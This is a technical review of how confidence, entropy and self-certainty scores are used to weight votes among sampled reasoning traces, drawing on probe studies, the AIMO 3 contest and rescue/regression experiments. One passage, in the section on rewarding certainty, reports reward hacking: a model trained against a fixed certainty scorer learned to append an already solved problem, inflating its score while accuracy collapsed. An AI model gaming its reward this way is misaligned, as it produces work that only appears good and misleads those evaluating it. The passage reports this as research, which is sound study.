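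Now suppose that every right trace scores 0.99 and every wrong trace scores 0.50. The calibration error rises to 0.23, because none of the traces that score 0.50 are right. But the vote improves, because the right answer to the second question now wins by 2.97 to 2.50.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gives a real example of the first case, using a probe that reads the hidden state just before the answer. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the probe's calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. Among answers to the same question, however, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model. Picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as majority voting.

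The researchers then trained the model to state the probe's score as its own confidence. They sampled 20 traces per training question, replaced the confidence written in each with the probe's score, and kept only the traces whose wording still fit the new number. Fine-tuning the base model on these traces reduced the calibration error of stated confidence to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual benchmarks.

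The recommended variant labels every trace of a training question with that question's average probe score. This lowered the error on the other benchmarks further, to 0.099. Even the labels for individual traces correlated at 0.987 with the question averages, so the training data contained little information about which trace was right.

Unsurprisingly, then, weighting votes by the trained ratings raised TriviaQA accuracy by less than half a point. The result may also not carry over to multi-step reasoning, because TriviaQA tests factual recall, where a model either knows the answer or does not. On MATH-500, the trivia-trained probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

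### Rewarding certainty itself

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), a team that included the inventors of self-certainty, used that score as the only reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They kept the GRPO formula but replaced correctness with the trace's self-certainty, so training needed no answer key. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 63.6%.

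After training, self-certainty still separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better than in the GRPO model. But the evaluation used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question, so the result compares answers to different questions, not several answers to the same one. The scorer also had to be updated along with the model during training. When a fixed copy of the original model supplied the scores, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed.

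*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a follow-up on programming that shares two authors with that paper, was less encouraging. Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four certainty rewards, including self-certainty. After 100 steps, these rewards had raised average self-certainty from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, while ordinary GRPO raised it only to 24.5. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, but the gap narrowed, so certainty distinguished them less well than after GRPO.

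The two studies differ in task, model and training settings, and neither measured discrimination within questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile their results. It found that such rewards amplify a model's existing preferences, which helps as long as confidence and correctness agree. It also found that all the methods eventually collapse.

Collapse also removes correct answers that a vote could have chosen. With one of Jin and colleagues' certainty rewards, the share of AIME 2024 questions with at least one correct answer in 32 traces fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between training steps 80 and 105.

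## Entropy-weighted voting in an olympiad contest, and the limit on reweighting

A vote can return the right answer only if at least one trace contains it, and even then it may lose. Both problems limited scores in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a 2026 contest on the machine learning competition platform Kaggle. Many entrants used entropy-weighted voting to choose their answers, under a tight limit on computing time.

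### One entry and its weights

In the Japanese-language talk *SOTAのさらに先へ*, Yoshihara (2026), an entrant from Sakana AI, says the contest used 110 new problems: 10 for reference, 50 for the public leaderboard and 50 for the private final ranking. The problems ranged in difficulty from national olympiads to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999. Each entry had five hours and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor for 50 problems.

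Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, documents one entry in detail. It ran eight attempts at each problem in parallel, using GPT-OSS-120B at a temperature of 1. Each attempt could write and run Python code. After startup and a safety reserve, the time limit left an average of 342 seconds per problem. As soon as four attempts gave the same answer, the software cancelled the rest, unless that answer was 0 or 1. A weighted vote then chose the final answer, with each attempt getting the weight

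w = 1 + 1 / (H + 0.1),

where H is its entropy, calculated from the five most probable tokens.

| Entropy H | Weight | Compared with H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 4.13 times |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 2.25 times |
| 0.2 | 4.33 | 1.63 times |
| 0.3 | 3.50 | 1.31 times |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.91 | 0.72 times |

These weights can differ a lot, but the early stop limits their effect. When the fourth matching answer arrives, no rival has more than three votes. To overturn a 4–3 lead, the three traces need an average weight more than a third higher than that of the four. If the leading traces have an entropy of 0.5, rivals at 0.3 just fail and rivals at 0.2 succeed. Overturning a 4–2 lead requires more than twice the average weight, and overturning a 4–1 lead requires an entropy of almost exactly zero. The weights matter mainly on problems where no answer gets four votes. In a 3–2 split, for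 example, if the three leading traces have an entropy of 0.5, the other two can win with an entropy below about 0.23.

The early stop also makes the entry partly favour short traces, because the first four matching answers tend to come from them. Hassid and colleagues had found short traces to be more accurate than long ones.

### What 21 runs can and cannot show

The entry solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 problems over 21 identical runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and scores ranging from 34 to 42. The submission log lists only 18 such runs, with the same average. Every run used the entropy weights, so these scores do not show whether the weights helped.

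Nitarach tested entropy voting separately only once, with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on ten practice problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved eight problems both with and without entropy voting. Ten problems are far too few to detect a small gain.

The contest was not much better suited to the question. A weighting that adds one percentage point of accuracy solves half a problem more per run. With a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 180 runs of each version, and the contest allowed one submission a day. A prompt that told the model to start with code scored 41 on its first run and then 38 and 34, so a single run can be misleading.

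Changing the model had a much larger effect. GPT-OSS-20B, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs. Its one run with 32 attempts scored 26 because each attempt had less time.

Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect the entropy weights to help much. Zhou and colleagues had found that for GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model in the same family, average entropy was barely better than guessing at telling right traces from wrong ones for the same question.

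### How other entrants chose their answers

Nakago (2026) reports in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that the most common approach in the contest was to sample attempts in parallel and take a majority or entropy-weighted vote. Nakago, a teammate of Yoshihara's, does not identify the winner's voting rule, but argues that entries with highly variable scores won. Problems arrived one at a time in random order, so an entry had to allocate time to each without access to the rest. A risky time plan could lower the average score and still produce the best score among hundreds of entrants. The best-scoring public notebook, whose inference pipeline Nitarach's entry built on, also had highly variable results.

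The winning score is therefore weak evidence for any voting rule. No entry reached the 47 points required for the $1.5 million overall prize.

Some entrants tried to replace the vote. Yoshihara considered GenSelect, a method from the previous contest's winning team in which the model compares several complete solutions and picks the best. Yoshihara estimated a possible gain of 8 points but found the results too variable. Another method, which gives the model several traces and asks for a better solution, seemed more promising but needed too much context. The final entry from Yoshihara's team used neither method. It relied on further training of GPT-OSS-120B and faster text generation, and scored 43 on the public problems and 41.5 on the private ones.

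### Two errors in the analysis of the contest entry

Nitarach also tried giving the eight attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, in the hope that their errors would be less correlated. None of these mixtures reliably improved the score. The explanation offered is that errors were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, because wrong answers scattered. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts on each problem. If v of N attempts are right, the estimate is

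ρ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)], with p = v/N.

Substituting v/N for p in this formula gives

ρ = −1 / (N − 1)

for every value of v except 0 and N, where the formula is undefined. With eight attempts the result is −0.143, whether three are right or six. With three attempts it is −0.5, and with 16 it is −0.067. Nitarach's 19 estimates all follow this pattern, so they reflect only the number of usable attempts. The formula also counts only right and wrong attempts, so five identical wrong answers give the same result as five different ones. Measuring scatter requires comparing the wrong answers themselves, as Althoubi's collision index does.

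The second error concerns how much a better selection rule could add. The contest hosts estimated that GPT-OSS-120B solves 45.5 of the 50 private problems at least once in 20 attempts (95% interval 43 to 48). This is 3.5 points above the best voting score, 42, but Nitarach writes that "six points" separate the two and attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote. The estimate is about six points above the average score, 39.3, which is the fairer baseline because the best of many runs is partly luck.

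Even the six-point gap overstates the losses from voting. The hosts' estimate allows 20 attempts per problem and the entry made at most eight, so on some problems the right answer would not have been among its attempts. The two figures also come from different problems, since the entry's scores are from the public set.

### Inverse-entropy voting

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, use a simpler entropy weight, w = 1/H, where H is the average entropy of a trace's tokens. It lacks the two constants in the contest formula, so the weights differ more. A trace with an entropy of 0.2 gets 2.5 times the weight of one with 0.5, compared with 1.6 times under the contest formula. The smallest entropy the method allows is 10⁻¹⁰, so a weight can reach ten billion.

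The entropy-weighted vote beat a plain vote in all six tests that compared them, each with six independent traces per question and a limit of 4,096 tokens per trace. On AIME, each of four models gained one question out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, one model gained one question out of 198 and another gained three. The AIME scores match the AIME 2024 figures in the main results, so all four models apparently answered the same 30 questions, and their gains could all come from the same question. Six traces also produce many ties, which any weighting will break.

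Most of Sharma and Chopra's experiments use a different procedure, in which the model repeatedly revises its earlier work and the vote covers the successive versions. In 30 tests, entropy weighting beat a plain vote 17 times, tied 12 times and lost once, with an average gain of 1.9 points. But giving later versions more weight, without any confidence score, gained 1.1 points, more than half as much.

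Sharma and Chopra also replaced the mean entropy with the median, maximum or minimum over a trace's tokens. In six tests, all four measures gave identical accuracy. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the method is robust and that the choice of formula matters little.

That reading is hard to reconcile with how different the weights should be. The entropy of five tokens cannot exceed 2.32 bits, and a trace of thousands of tokens will usually contain at least one very uncertain step. Maximum entropies should therefore be similar, which makes the vote almost a plain count. Minimum entropies are close to zero, where tiny differences change the weights enormously. Suppose four traces give a wrong answer and two give the right one. If the minimum is 0.000001 for one right trace and 0.00001 for the other five, the right answer wins by 1,100,000 to 400,000 because of the single most certain token. If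 every trace contains a token whose entropy rounds to zero, all the weights are equal and the vote is a plain count.

The plain vote, however, scored 70.2% for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, while all four entropy measures scored 74.2%, a difference of eight questions. Nearly equal weights could explain part of this gap by breaking ties, but four measures would be unlikely to break them equally well every time. The exact match between the four measures in all six tests is more likely to reflect a calculation error than robustness.

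In another check in the same paper, accuracy did not change when the entropy calculation used the 10, 15 or 20 most probable tokens instead of five. This result is easier to believe, since unlikely tokens hardly affect entropy.

### The right answer is often missing

Ma and Zhang measured how often none of the 16 traces for a question contains the right answer, using DeepSeek-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their 150 questions came from five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026.

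The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one trace had the right answer in 87.7%. Reweighting could therefore add at most 9.3 percentage points, by correcting the 43% of wrong votes where at least one trace had the right answer.

Real scores will recover much less than 9.3 points, because they can overturn only narrow leads. The better rank-weighting results in 2026 were gains of about one to two points, though with different models and questions.

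The share of correctable errors also depends on the model, the questions and the number of traces. Yoshihara tested GPT-OSS-120B with Python on 285 competition problems. A vote over eight attempts was right on 77.9% of problems, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 92.3%. So for about 65% of the problems the vote got wrong, the right answer appeared somewhere in the 16 attempts, though fewer would have had it among the eight that voted.

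After further training with reinforcement learning, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.8%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 92.3% to 90.2%. This left less room for a better selection rule to improve accuracy.

### Rescues and regressions

Producing new answers can get past this limit, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a *rescue* and a change from right to wrong a *regression*.

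They compared three sources of new answers: eight more traces from the original model, eight Python programs that the original model wrote and the software ran, and eight traces from a different model. A new answer replaced the voted answer only if enough of the eight traces or programs agreed on it. More traces from the original model rarely changed the voted answer. The table gives the net change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the programs and from a more accurate second model.

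| Agreement required | Programs by the same model | Traces by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +2.15 | +8.59 |
| 6 of 8 | +2.59 | +5.04 |
| 7 of 8 | +2.52 | +3.19 |
| 8 of 8 | +1.70 | +0.30 |

With five votes required, the programs made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, and the stronger model made 9.04 rescues and 0.44 regressions. With six required, the programs made no regressions and lost few rescues. Requiring all eight votes reduced the stronger model's rescues to 0.52, with 0.22 regressions. At that threshold, the changes came from only eight distinct questions for the programs and five for the stronger model, so those rates are very uncertain.

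The stronger model produced large gains mostly because it was more accurate on its own. With five votes required, Qwen3-30B's traces raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a plain vote among the same eight Qwen3 traces scored 84.0%, so the 16 DeepSeek traces added nothing. Using a less accurate helper model changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.5 points, and none of those changes was clearly different from zero.

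The gain from programs is more informative because the same model wrote them. When the original vote was wrong, at least six of eight new reasoning traces repeated the wrong answer in 24.7% of cases, while at least six programs did so in only 6.5%. The programs' main weakness was that many didn't work. In 40.1% of these cases, fewer than six produced a usable answer.

Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, executing the programs changed 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.5). When the model predicted the outputs of the same programs instead, no votes changed. But the 15 changes involved only five distinct questions.

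Programs might add less in a contest like AIMO 3, where each attempt can already run code. On Yoshihara's 285 problems, access to Python raised GPT-OSS-120B's single-attempt accuracy from 64.7% to 72.6%, a gain of 7.9 points, compared with 5.3 points from voting over eight attempts.
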